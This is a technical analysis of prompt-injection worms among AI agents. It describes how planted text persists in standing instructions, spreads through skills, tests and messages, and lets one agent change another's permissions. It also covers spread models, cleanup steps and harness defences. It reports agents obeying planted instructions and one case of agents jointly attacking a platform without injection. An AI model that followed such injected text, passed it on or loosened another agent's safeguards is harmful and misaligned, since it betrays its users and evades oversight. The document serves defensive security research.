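Anthropic's Claude Code enforces permission rules itself instead of relying on the model to follow them. An attacker who gets a setting changed therefore doesn't have to persuade the next model, so the biggest gap is between settings and the layers below them. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* describes similar layers in Codex, where a configuration file sets hard limits, the instruction file is always on, and skills load only when relevant.

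OpenClaw ranks its standing instructions above skills and skills above memory. But *AgentWorm* points out that nothing enforces this ranking. An attacker can use a skill's setup steps to get the agent to edit its standing instructions file, and the attacker's text then gains that file's authority.

The danger of a saved instruction can also depend on where it appears in the model's context window. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, searched the source code of three agent frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could save text that the framework would later show to a model. The frameworks loaded text from 26 of these places into the part of the context window that holds the user's messages, and from the other five into the system prompt. Models complied more often with planted text when it appeared with the user's messages, although Zha and Wang describe the rates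 only as "high" and "lower". One of the 26 places is a task list that an agent checks on a timer. This list may be more dangerous than a policy file, even though a developer might worry about it less.

### A worm that survives restarts

The most detailed measurements of persistence come from *AgentWorm*, first released in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*. The researchers attacked an unmodified version of OpenClaw, which loads its standing instructions at the start of each session without checking who last changed them.

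An attack counted as a success only if it completed three stages. First, the agent had to write the attacker's text into its standing instructions (persistence). Then, after a restart, a new session had to carry out the harmful action (execution). Finally, the infected agent had to include the attacker's text in its reply to a harmless message in a new chat (propagation). The planted text therefore had one part that applied when a session started and another that applied whenever the agent answered in a shared channel.

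An infected agent passed the text to each new agent by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sending the text directly. The harmful action was collecting details about the computer, wasting its resources, or fetching new instructions from an address the attacker controlled. The researchers ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent had up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation.

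The table gives the percentage of trials that completed all three stages.

| Model | All routes | Web page | Shared skill | Direct message |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84 | 66 | 91 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78 | 73 | 89 | 71 |
| GLM-5 | 56 | 39 | 90 | 39 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56 | 42 | 87 | 39 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40 | 37 | 53 | 31 |
| All models | 63 | 51 | 82 | 55 |

Shared skills were the most effective route against four of the five models. GLM-5 resisted most direct messages but accepted nine in ten skills, perhaps because a change to the standing instructions looks normal during setup. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker, raising the success rate against DeepSeek from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all three.

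Attacks sent to GLM-5 by direct message succeeded 62% of the time when the harmful action was collecting details about the computer, and 16% of the time when it was fetching new orders. The researchers' results therefore contradict their claim that success didn't depend on the harmful action.

The text persisted through restarts once an agent had saved it. In a separate test, the researchers restarted 90 infected agents five times each. No agent removed the text by itself, and all 90 still had it in their standing instructions at the end. On average, the agents repeated the harmful action after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

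The researchers also let the infection spread for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. A link or a skill gives every agent an exact copy, but each agent rewrites the text when it sends a direct message. This weakened the wording, and an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer. The restart and chain tests appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so chains through other models would probably be shorter.

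Hermes Agent, a separate framework, was harder to infect. It scans new skills for suspicious commands and gives the model a skill's full text only on demand. The scanner blocked the original attacks every time. After the researchers rewrote them, the attacks passed the scanner and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax, compared with 91% for shared skills on OpenClaw. Hermes keeps one personality file for the whole machine, so a single successful change to it affects every session there.

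These figures come from a quiet test network. Real channels contain other traffic, and a person might notice a request from one agent for another to edit its rules. The trials also did not include models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

### What a sandbox stops

OpenClaw has two built-in controls that could interrupt this cycle. One limits the shell commands an agent can run. The other, a sandbox, runs the agent's tools in a temporary container and discards the container's files when the session ends. The researchers tested both on four of the models.

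| Stage completed | No control | Limited commands | Sandbox |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Persistence | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Execution | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Propagation | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Limiting the commands that agents could run prevented the harmful action but hardly affected the spread, because OpenClaw agents edit files with a separate tool. The researchers call agents that spread the instruction without carrying out the harmful action "asymptomatic carriers". A developer who looked only for damage would miss them.

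The sandbox's zeros follow from its design, because it discards the file an agent would use to infect its next session. But the propagation test began in a new chat, after the file was gone, so an agent in a sandbox might still forward an instruction during the conversation in which it received it. Zha and Wang saw this on one framework, where an instruction still spread but no longer persisted after they took away an agent's ability to write files.

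A coding agent can't protect later sessions by discarding its files, because the files are its work. By default, the sandbox for shell commands in Anthropic's Claude Code allows writing anywhere in the current folder and its subfolders. A project's standing instructions are often in that folder. To get the same protection without discarding files, a developer would have to make those instructions read-only or review every change before it leaves a temporary copy of the project.

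Few OpenClaw users seem to have turned the sandbox on. *AgentWorm* examined 50 configurations that people had used and published on GitHub, and none enabled it. Authentication was required in 31 of the 50, but it does not stop an instruction that arrives through a permitted channel. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, so the share of all users who enable the sandbox could be higher than zero.

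Written warnings were a weaker defence. The strictest warning told agents never to change their own files because of a message, a web page or a skill, and it reduced the attacks' overall success rate from 65% to 37%. The warning and the attacker's text ended up in the same file with the same authority, and models often followed whichever gave more specific steps.

### Carrying an instruction in test code

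Coding agents share code even when they don't share instructions or memory. In the chain of test files from *CARI*, released in October 2026, the first agent encountered the instruction in an error message from a service someone else controlled, while fixing a failed test. Each later agent encountered it by running the test that the previous agent had written.

The chain reached all five planned hops with each of three models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codestral-2508. Each agent started with no memory, so clearing memory between hops would have made no difference.

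The researchers warn that this result shows such a chain is feasible but doesn't estimate the chance of success at each hop. They don't report how many chains they ran. They chose an easy action, sending out the machine's network address, which had succeeded in every trial of their main experiment. Requests to add a fake login key succeeded in 80% of trials. At that rate, only about a third of chains would complete five hops, even if every agent planted the next test correctly. The chain results don't cover Codex or Claude Code, although both products complied every time they were asked for the network address in a single step.

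Another experiment in the same paper suggests why tests carry malicious instructions so well. The researchers gave agents the same malicious text in three settings and made sure the agents read it each time.

| Where the agent met the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| A debugging document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log about the current failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error message returned after the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

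Each percentage covers 45 trials. When an agent runs a planted test, the text comes back as the result of the agent's own action, and the agent has to deal with that result to finish its task. Test code ranks lowest in authority, but the next session may still obey an instruction in a test more readily than one in a document.

### Changing another agent's settings

A compromised agent can also change the rules that another agent's harness enforces. In 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval requests. Vendors responded by restricting agents' access to their own settings. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that running two different agents in the same place reintroduced the vulnerability.

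In September 2025, Rehberger described an attack on a developer who uses Copilot and Claude Code on the same project, in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. Planted text compromises Copilot, which can't freely change its own settings but can write to Claude Code's. Copilot may approve commands for Claude Code in advance, add an attacker's program to the tools that Claude Code starts, or edit Claude Code's standing instructions. These changes take effect when the developer next opens Claude Code, which could then loosen Copilot's restrictions.

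Rehberger demonstrated the step from Copilot to Claude Code on video but gave no success rate. The agents don't need to exchange messages, so blocking the message channel wouldn't help. Microsoft decided the reported issue wasn't severe enough for an immediate fix.

Vendors have since closed parts of this route. Anthropic now says that Claude Code never automatically approves writes to certain protected folders, except in a mode that bypasses permission checks and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. The five it names include Claude Code's own folder and the one where the editor VS Code stores a project's settings. Copilot keeps many of its settings in the VS Code folder, so the rule also makes it harder for Claude Code to "free" Copilot by changing them.

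According to *Codex CLI Split Permissions* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex always keeps its own settings folder read-only, even if the developer has allowed writing to the rest of the project. Vaughan's list of protected folders doesn't include Claude Code's settings folder, but developers can protect other folders themselves. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes another tool's settings folder read-only.

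Anthropic has also limited what a changed file can do. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a project's settings files can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses checks. This applies no matter which agent changed the file, so it helps even when the change came from another vendor's agent. The restriction on auto mode achieves less now that most sessions start in that mode by default. Project files can still select a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking.

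It is unclear whether Microsoft has since stopped Copilot from writing to other agents' settings. Standing instructions also remain exposed when they are stored in a project's main folder, outside the protected folders. Agents often have good reason to update these instructions, so a vendor can't lock them as easily as a settings file.

### Breaking the sequence

All these attacks that go through files follow a pattern that Zha and Wang write as

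W(f) → R(f) → A

An agent saves attacker-influenced text to a file. Later, a model reads that file and takes a high-risk action, such as running a command, changing a rule or messaging another agent. Days may pass between these steps, so a check that examines one action at a time can miss the connection.

Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because the file does nothing until a model reads it. They distinguish between an exposed read, which puts the text in front of a model, and an opaque read, in which an ordinary program inspects the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code. (Settings are a partial exception in practice, since a harness can act on them without a model, but Zha and Wang count loading them as an exposed read too.)

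Their proposed defence has four parts:

- The harness marks files that may contain an attacker's text and refuses to show them to a model that can still take high-risk actions.
- Agents can't change their core rules while they are running.
- Notes that agents write go into a holding area. The harness loads them in later sessions only if they fit a fixed format and stay within limits on their source, authority and lifetime.
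- After a model reads text from outside, including a peer's message, the harness blocks high-risk actions or asks a person to approve them.

Zha and Wang prove that an attacker's text can't complete the sequence under this defence. The proof assumes that the harness detects every relevant read and action, that the marks on files persist from one session to the next, and that a model can never remove them. These conditions are hard to meet for a coding agent whose commands can read and write files directly.

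The defence blocked every attack that the paper demonstrated on one framework. The paper reports that normal work continued, but gives no count of wrongly blocked actions or measure of delay. The defence could be very disruptive for coding agents. After a session read a stranger's bug report, the harness would mark every file the session edited, and the next session couldn't read that code without giving up its riskier abilities. The session also couldn't message a peer without approval. Locked rules and a fixed format for saved notes would interfere much less with daily work.

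### Cleaning up after a cascade

Nobody seems to have tested a procedure for cleaning up a fleet of coding agents, but these results suggest that the developer has to take all three of these steps, in order: stop the agents, cancel the credentials they could reach, and remove the written copies of the instruction.

Before cleaning any files, the developer should stop every session that could have received the instruction. A running session still has the instruction in its context window, so it can write it back into a file that the developer has just cleaned. Background and cloud sessions should be stopped even if they are idle, because a message can start them working again. The developer should also stop any timers and programs that the agents started, since a program may keep running after its session closes.

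Next, the developer should cancel the old credentials without waiting for the search for copies to finish, because someone who has stolen a key can use it without any agent. To be safe, the developer should assume the attacker has every key the compromised sessions could read, and cancel them all, because an agent may have read keys that don't appear in the logs. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands read most of the computer by default, and Duke University found in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything there regardless of its configuration.

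The developer can then remove the copies, starting with settings, since these can take effect before a model has read anything. A search for the attacker's exact words will miss copies that agents have rewritten. It is more reliable to list every file changed since the first agent read the instruction and compare each with an earlier version. Version control makes this fairly easy for the project itself, but it usually doesn't cover saved notes, personal settings or copies of the project on other machines.

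Cleanup also has to remove the original source, whether it is an issue, a skill or a web page, or at least block agents from reading it. Otherwise the first new session may pick up the instruction again. In the version of *AgentWorm* that fetched its instructions from a web address, the saved text could be just a link, so harmless-looking links also need checking.

Giving this search to an ordinary coding agent would be risky, because the agent would have to read the attacker's text while still able to write files and send messages. A plain text search or a file comparison avoids that problem. If the developer needs a model's help, the model should have no tools that can change files, run commands or contact other agents.

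The developer should issue new credentials last, because if a copy of the injected instruction remains, the next session may hand the new keys to the attacker as well. A cautious developer would first restart one session without credentials, approve its actions by hand and check whether any of the removed text comes back.

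## How far a cascade spreads across a fleet

How many agents a developer has to clean up after an attack depends mainly on how many peers each compromised agent writes to, and on how likely each peer is to act on the message and pass it on. If a compromised agent messages n peers, and each one adopts and relays the instruction with probability p, the expected number of new cases is

R = np

R is the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. The chance of at least one new case is

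1 − (1 − p)^n

because the attack stops only if all n peers fail to pass it on, and each fails with probability 1 − p. This second formula assumes that the peers respond independently of each other.

The table covers a fleet of 12 agents in which each can reach the other 11. The second and third columns come directly from the two formulas. The last two columns cover the whole cascade, including the first agent, assuming every compromised agent messages each of the others once.

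| Chance per message (p) | R | At least one new case | Average number of agents compromised in the end | Chance of losing more than half the fleet |
| --: | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 43% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 69% | 4.1 | 26% |
| 0.20 | 2.2 | 91% | 9.4 | 84% |

At p = 0.05, the attack often reaches a second agent but rarely spreads much further. Each doubling of p affects the whole fleet far more than it affects the first step. In the earlier invented example, each message had a 9% chance of producing another sender, which would give this fleet an R of 0.99.

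### Why the threshold at 1 is only approximate

In a very large fleet, the first compromised agent compromises R others on average, those compromise R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each step is smaller than the last and the chain dies out. If R is above 1, the number of compromised agents grows until they run short of new peers.

A small fleet has no such sharp boundary, partly because a chain can die out by chance while only a few agents are compromised. At R = 1.1, the first compromised agent has a 31% chance of compromising no other agent. About four in five chains would die out even if every compromised agent had 11 fresh peers to write to.

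A small fleet also runs out of uncompromised agents quickly. Once five of the 12 agents are compromised, the next sender can reach only seven that aren't, so at p = 0.10 it compromises 0.7 more on average. That is below the threshold, even though no agent has become harder to compromise.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) simulated the spread of a false claim among 32 agents that could also correct it. A run counted as an outbreak if at least seven agents passed the claim on. With R at 0.64, 4.6% of 500 runs became outbreaks, and with R at 1.20, 19.6% did. An R above 1 made an outbreak more likely, but most runs still stayed small.

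### A projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* uses the success rates from its trials to project how the attack would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. It uses a susceptible-infected-susceptible model, which epidemiologists use for diseases that people can catch again. In this model, the attack can compromise an agent again after someone has cleaned it up.

Each compromised agent meets k peers per cycle of interaction, so it produces β new cases in a cycle when nearly all agents are still clean:

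β = k × success rate

At the end of each cycle, people or software clean up a share γ of the compromised agents. If new cases outpace cleanup, the outbreak settles at a level where the two balance. The share of agents compromised at that point, called the endemic share, is

1 − 1/R

Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model in the trials, had a success rate of 0.40. With k = 5, β is 2.00, so each compromised agent adds two more per cycle. With γ = 0.05, it stays compromised for 20 cycles on average, which would suggest an R of 2.00/0.05 = 40. The researchers instead convert both figures from steps per cycle to continuous rates:

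R = ln(1 + β) / −ln(1 − γ)

For Kimi, R is 1.099/0.0513, or about 21, and the endemic share is 95%. For Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant model, R is about 32 and the endemic share is 97%. The paper also uses the label R₀ for β itself, so it gives Kimi an "R₀" of 2.00 as well as the much higher figure. The lower figure is the number of new cases in one cycle, while the higher one covers the whole time an agent stays compromised.

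Faster cleanup greatly lowers the projected spread. If people clean up half the compromised agents in each cycle, R falls to between 1.6 and 2.4 and the endemic share to between 37% and 58%. By the researchers' formula, frequent cleanup alone could prevent a large outbreak, although they conclude that it can't. For Kimi, it would have to clear more than two-thirds of the compromised agents in each cycle.

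That conclusion also depends on the success rate used in the model. The 0.40 for Kimi allows up to three attempts per victim, and the first attempt succeeded in only 22% of trials. At 22%, the endemic share is still 93% if cleanup is slow, but only about 7% if people clean up half the compromised agents in each cycle.

The projected speed is even less certain. In one passage the researchers expect agents like Minimax to approach saturation in about five cycles, but in another they say seven or eight. At their growth rate, a cascade starting from one agent would produce about 3,800 cases in five cycles, less than a tenth of the population.

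In the model, every agent also meets five peers in every cycle, regardless of who owns them. The researchers expect real spread to be slower, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might intervene. An endemic share means little for a fleet of 12, because 37% is only four or five agents, and a short run of luck or one attentive developer could clear the infection from all of them.

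### A measured outbreak

*Share-Borne AI Virus* reports measurements to compare with this projection. Besides small test groups, the researchers built three simulated groups of 30 personal assistants, whose users asked them to read, write and edit files over up to 60 time steps. At the start, three assistants in each group held a file containing the attack. They ran each of four models once in each group, for a total of 12 runs, and traced each compromised assistant to the last suspect file it had read.

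The table gives the reproduction number for assistants compromised early and late in a run.

| Model | R, up to step 15 | R, steps 16–30 | Assistants compromised in the end |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |

R fell because fewer clean assistants remained, much as in the fleet of 12. The fall looks steeper than it was because assistants compromised late in the run had less time to affect others.

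Spread was very uneven, which the averages obscure. Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading. Of the 318 compromised assistants, 53% never compromised another, while the most active fifth caused 69% of the spread. In one run, a single file kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 cases. One assistant compromised 19 others directly, which accounts for much of Kimi's high early figure. Luna was the exception, as none of its assistants compromised more than three others.

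Superspreading makes an outbreak from a single agent less predictable. In a rough calculation from the pooled results, such an outbreak has about a 64% chance of dying out by itself in a large population, given an early R of 1.66 and the measured variation in how many others each compromised agent infects. If that variation were purely random, the chance would be about 33% at the same R. A developer who has seen several attacks die out therefore can't conclude that R is below 1.

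These reproduction numbers are less than a tenth of those in the *AgentWorm* projection, although most of the assistants were easy to compromise. In the study's smaller groups, an assistant that read a file carrying the attack adopted its goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that uncompromised assistants read carried the attack. Its spread depended mostly on when someone opened an infected file, so it grew by roughly one assistant every two time steps instead of multiplying. Direct messages between coding agents could remove much of this delay, because an agent can send one without a person opening a file.

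Several features of the experiment favoured the attack. The researchers arranged the schedule so that two to six separate files could carry the attack to every assistant, partly to keep outbreaks from dying out immediately. They had also tuned the attack text for each model until it spread, and an outside service restored the full text at each hop. In a test without that service on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third in 12%.

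Attacks with dangerous goals also spread less far. Many of the planted goals were harmless, such as a false preference for a soft drink. When the researchers used only dangerous goals, such as weakening a firewall, the share of runs in which the attack reached a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% for Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Chains, hubs and full connections

The formula R = np treats every agent as equally well connected, but real fleets are connected in different ways. A team with a lead resembles a star with the lead as its hub, while separate sessions that can all message each other form a fully connected network.

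Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, compared these shapes using six frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a false notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In chains, the claim spread one agent at a time. In stars, it spread to all the workers at once after the hub accepted it. In fully connected groups, it reached nearly every agent within three steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the claim, including in some where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

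When the claim began with the first agent, the network's shape therefore affected how fast it spread more than how far. The starting point mattered much more. In the two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that began at the hub reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If a coding team's lead agent reads bug reports from strangers, a bad report enters at the hub, where it can spread furthest.

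Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early growth that takes the network into account:

βρ > δ

Here β is the chance that a message over one connection leads the receiver to adopt the claim in a given round, and δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the connections as a whole can amplify a small disturbance. For 12 agents, ρ is 11 if every agent is connected to every other, and about 3.3 if one hub exchanges messages with 11 workers.

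For a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the condition never predicts growth. An instruction can still travel the chain's whole length, with each agent compromising only the next one. Xie and colleagues' best fit for chains was a 92% chance of adoption at each step. At that rate, an instruction that each agent sends only once would reach the last of 12 agents 40% of the time.

More connections don't always help an attacker. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 10,000 agents that had already agreed on one of two words. The agents followed response patterns taken from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to make the group switch.

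In the network with the strongest hubs, the median was 3% of all agents if the committed ones were at the hubs, 16% if the researchers placed them at random, and 35% if they had few connections. For most models, a fully connected group was harder to overturn than a sparse one, which seems to contradict Xie and colleagues. But the tasks differ. One message could be enough to make an agent rely on a false notice, whereas an agent choosing a word considered its last five interactions. In a fully connected group, those were mostly with agents that still held the old view.

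The simulation involved no prompt injection and no harmful action, so its percentages don't transfer to coding agents. It suggests that extra connections help the attacker when agents act on a single message, and may help the defender when agents compare messages from several peers.

The number of connections also matters less if each agent's total communication is fixed. Niu and colleagues prove that, in their model, if all agents are equally easy to persuade, R stays the same when they divide the same total communication among more recipients. In the fleet of 12, an agent that can send only three messages has an R of 3p, however many peers are on its list.

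### When an average rate misleads

Attacks also differ in ways that a single value of p doesn't capture. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim, it usually corrupted the final result in fewer than one run in eight. When they presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it corrupted the result in at least 85% of runs on five of the six frameworks. A developer who measures p with one wording could therefore misjudge whether the fleet is above or below the threshold for another.

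Agents can differ just as much. In an experiment by Niu and colleagues, six copies of Grok 4.3 answered invented questions with two possible answers. Each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and received a false answer from a peer with a stated reliability of 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model chose the answer with the higher stated reliability, or said it was unsure when the two were equal. The table gives the average results.

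| Connections per agent | Share of contacted peers that accepted the false answer | New cases from the first agent | Share of the other five agents reached in the end |
| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.67 | 33% |

The third column is np with p fixed at one-third. With five connections, R was well above 1, but the false answer spread no further than with four. Only the two agents with the least reliable private sources would ever accept it. If each contact had instead carried a one-third chance of acceptance, the answer could have kept spreading.

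Independent failure is the least safe assumption to make about a fleet of coding agents, because the agents often run on the same model with the same instructions. Suppose an attacker's messages succeed 10% of the time on average. If the 11 peers respond independently, the chance of at least one new case is 69%. But the 10% could also mean that one message in ten works on every copy of the model and the other nine work on none. The chance of any spread is then only 10%, but any spread compromises all 11 peers at once. The expected number of new cases is 1.1 either way.

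An attacker with access to the same model can try out messages beforehand and send only one that works, so the second situation, where most attacks fail outright, may protect a developer less than it seems to. This testing can be cheap. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers found an attack that spread on GPT-OSS-120B after 109 trial runs and $1.71 in calls to that model. For Luna they needed 4,002 runs and $199, not counting the cost of the AI agent that ran the search. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop.

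Real fleets probably fall between the two extremes, because agents that share a model still have different tasks and conversations. In the same study's small test groups, the share of Luna assistants compromised ranged from none to all across groups with similar workloads. The researchers attribute this variation mainly to which files the assistants happened to share, so it isn't direct evidence of correlated responses. But the variation is a second reason to doubt that a fleet's outcome will be close to the average.

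### Coding agents in practice

The most relevant measurement for coding agents comes from Xue and colleagues, whose compromised worker got at least one of its two teammates to adopt the malicious change in 13% to 40% of runs. The average chance per teammate was therefore between about 7%, if only one adopted it in each of those runs, and 40%, if both did. If the same chance applied in a fleet of 12, and every agent that adopted the change relayed it to all the others, R would be between 0.7 and 4.4. We therefore can't tell from the data whether such a fleet would be below or above the threshold.

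The outbreaks in these studies took place in test environments or simulations. Neither *AgentWorm* nor *Share-Borne AI Virus* documents an attacker-led cascade among coding agents in ordinary use. Agents have acted together on a large scale for other reasons. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, without an injection from an outside attacker.

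*Share-Borne AI Virus* describes two more cases that come closer to a deliberate cascade. Injections that copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while OpenAI was training its models to resist attacks, but OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tools. On Moltbook, 506 posts containing injections aimed at other agents appeared within 72 hours. Someone, or some agent, was evidently trying to spread instructions there, but the number of posts doesn't show whether any agents followed them.

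## Controls on the receiving agent

The harness enforces some controls on a receiving agent, while others are instructions that the model might not follow. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation lists both kinds together, so developers have to read closely to see which ones are enforced.

### Fixed rules and instructions to the model

Anthropic lists four limits on a peer's message. The harness enforces three of them: the message can't answer a permission prompt, commands in its text don't run, and any action that needs permission still triggers the usual prompt. The fourth, that the receiver must never change its configuration because a peer asked, is only an instruction to the model. MacRumors reported the permission-prompt and configuration limits in one sentence, as if they were equally firm.

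The harness supports this instruction by asking before most edits to settings files. But according to Anthropic, in `bypassPermissions` mode it asks only before attempts to delete the computer's root or home directory. Protecting the settings then depends mainly on the model following the instruction.

Anthropic tightened these rules in 2026. Matins (2026), a series of briefs on software updates, reported in early June that messages relayed from other Claude sessions no longer carried the user's authority. Receiving agents now refuse permission requests in such messages, and auto mode blocks them. Two weeks later, it reported that scheduled tasks and automatic signals from other services could no longer approve pending actions in auto mode. Anthropic evidently had to close several routes to limit approval to the user.

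Since the June change, a message from another agent no longer carries authority, but the receiving agent can still use its own privileges to act on the request if its model decides that the request is reasonable. Context Studios' *Claude Code 2.1.166* therefore goes too far in concluding that an agent can no longer use the developer's privileges by asking another agent to act.

The community tool described in Glama's *claude-mesh* lacks the rule on approvals. It connects Claude Code sessions on different people's computers. If one person's session tries to run a risky command, the tool is designed to send the permission prompt to a teammate's Claude, which can allow the command. The teammate can answer personally, but the design doesn't require it. An attacker who has compromised the teammate's agent could therefore approve commands on the first person's machine.

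This feature is off by default, and both sides have to enable it. It is also unfinished, because the tool can return an answer but can't yet turn Claude Code's prompt into an outgoing request. It relies on an experimental Claude Code interface for outside channels, which accepts such answers. So the ban on peer approvals covers Claude Code's built-in messages, but a developer can install another channel that gets around it.

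### Accept, hold and refuse

Before a message reaches the model, the receiving harness decides whether to deliver it. A developer can set this decision in advance with one of three values, which Anthropic defines as follows:

- With "accept", Claude Code delivers every message.
- With "hold", it announces each message but keeps it from the model until the setting changes to "accept".
- With "refuse", it drops every message.

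If the developer hasn't chosen a value, Claude Code compares the permission modes of the two sessions. It treats any session that doesn't bypass permission prompts as one that asks for permission. The table shows the default result.

| Sender | Receiver asks for permission | Receiver bypasses prompts |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Asks for permission | Delivered | Held |
| Bypasses prompts | Held | Delivered |
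| Doesn't state its mode | Delivered | Held |

Claude Code therefore delivers messages without a hold between two sessions that both bypass prompts. This is the most dangerous pair, since the receiver can act on a message without a person approving either the message or the action. A developer who runs the whole fleet this way gets no protection from the default hold. Anthropic advises bypassing prompts only in an isolated environment, such as a container. Sessions in one container can message each other but not sessions outside it, so isolation limits how far a cascade can spread. It doesn't protect credentials inside the container.

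The modes grouped as asking for permission include auto mode, the usual default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Two sessions with the default settings therefore exchange messages without a hold, and the receiver can often act without asking a person.

The classifier still provides some protection. According to Matins, auto mode blocks certain destructive commands that the user didn't ask for, including ones that discard uncommitted work or dismantle cloud servers. That should prevent such damage when a peer requests it, but it gives less protection against a request to run an ordinary-looking script.

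When the default rule holds a message in an interactive terminal, Claude Code opens a dialog with the sender's name and a preview. The developer can approve or reject the message, and Claude Code drops it if there is no answer within five minutes. Sessions in the desktop app, the VS Code extension or scripts can't show the dialog, so Claude Code drops the held message after five minutes unless a change of mode or settings releases it first.

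This is a safe way to fail, but it makes messaging unreliable for unattended workers. Anthropic suggests starting such a worker with "accept", which removes the comparison of modes. If the developer instead puts "accept" in their personal settings, it applies to every session they run.

"Refuse" is the strongest of these controls because the model never receives the message. It suits a session that holds release credentials and doesn't need advice from its peers. Sending is a separate permission, so the developer can also remove the messaging tools from a session that reads strangers' bug reports, though that session can then no longer message its own subagents or teammates. A session set to "Refuse" looks normal in its own status display and in other local sessions' lists, so the developer has to check the settings files to confirm that the block is on.

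### Labels and the ranking of instructions

Many fleets need messages between agents, so the receiving model has to judge some of them. It relies on the harness's label to identify the source, and on training to rank the user's instructions above those from other sources.

Such training works well against familiar attacks. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested GPT-5.2 as an agent with simulated email, banking, travel and office tools. With no defence beyond the model's own training, the agent followed an attacker's instruction in only 0.2% of 935 cases.

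However, the attacks came from an existing benchmark, so this rate doesn't measure how well the model resists an attacker who revises the wording after each failure. Ranking sources also helps only if the model correctly identifies the source, and the results from Ye and colleagues suggest that models don't do this reliably.

### Forged origins

Choi and colleagues found an attack, which they call agent data injection, that misleads models about the source of text without giving them an instruction to reject. The model mistakes the attacker's text for trustworthy information, such as the name of a comment's author, and continues the user's task.

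Suppose a developer asks an agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer recommended on GitHub. The agent's tool returns a list of comments, each with an author, a role and some text. GitHub supplies the author and role, so a stranger who comments controls only the text of their own comment. In that text, the stranger imitates the boundary between two comments and then adds what looks like a second comment from the maintainer. An ordinary program would treat it as one comment, but a model may read it as two.

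Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the stranger's command in this attack, although they generally refused commands that visibly came from an ordinary user. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent's own work. The agents took this as evidence that they had already reviewed the code, and merged the malicious change without reading it.

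The imitation doesn't have to be exact. Tools often mark punctuation inside a comment as plain text, which stops conventional programs from misreading it, but the models misread it anyway. Attacks on GPT-5.2 worked about as often with several kinds of wrong punctuation. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the standard attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests on JSON data.

The researchers then ran 108 of these attacks on the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the ordinary injections. The table shows the results for the agent alone and with three added defences.

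| Defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks completed |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules on permitted actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Random tags mark each genuine field with an unpredictable code. On simple questions about a record, they cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, even when the attacker guessed the code. They were less effective in full tasks because some attacks only had to add a false item to a list, such as an extra payment that the agent then included in a total.

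Filters that look for suspicious text hardly helped. One caught about a third of the ordinary injections but none of the forged data. Another model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request let 94 of the 108 attacks through, since the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

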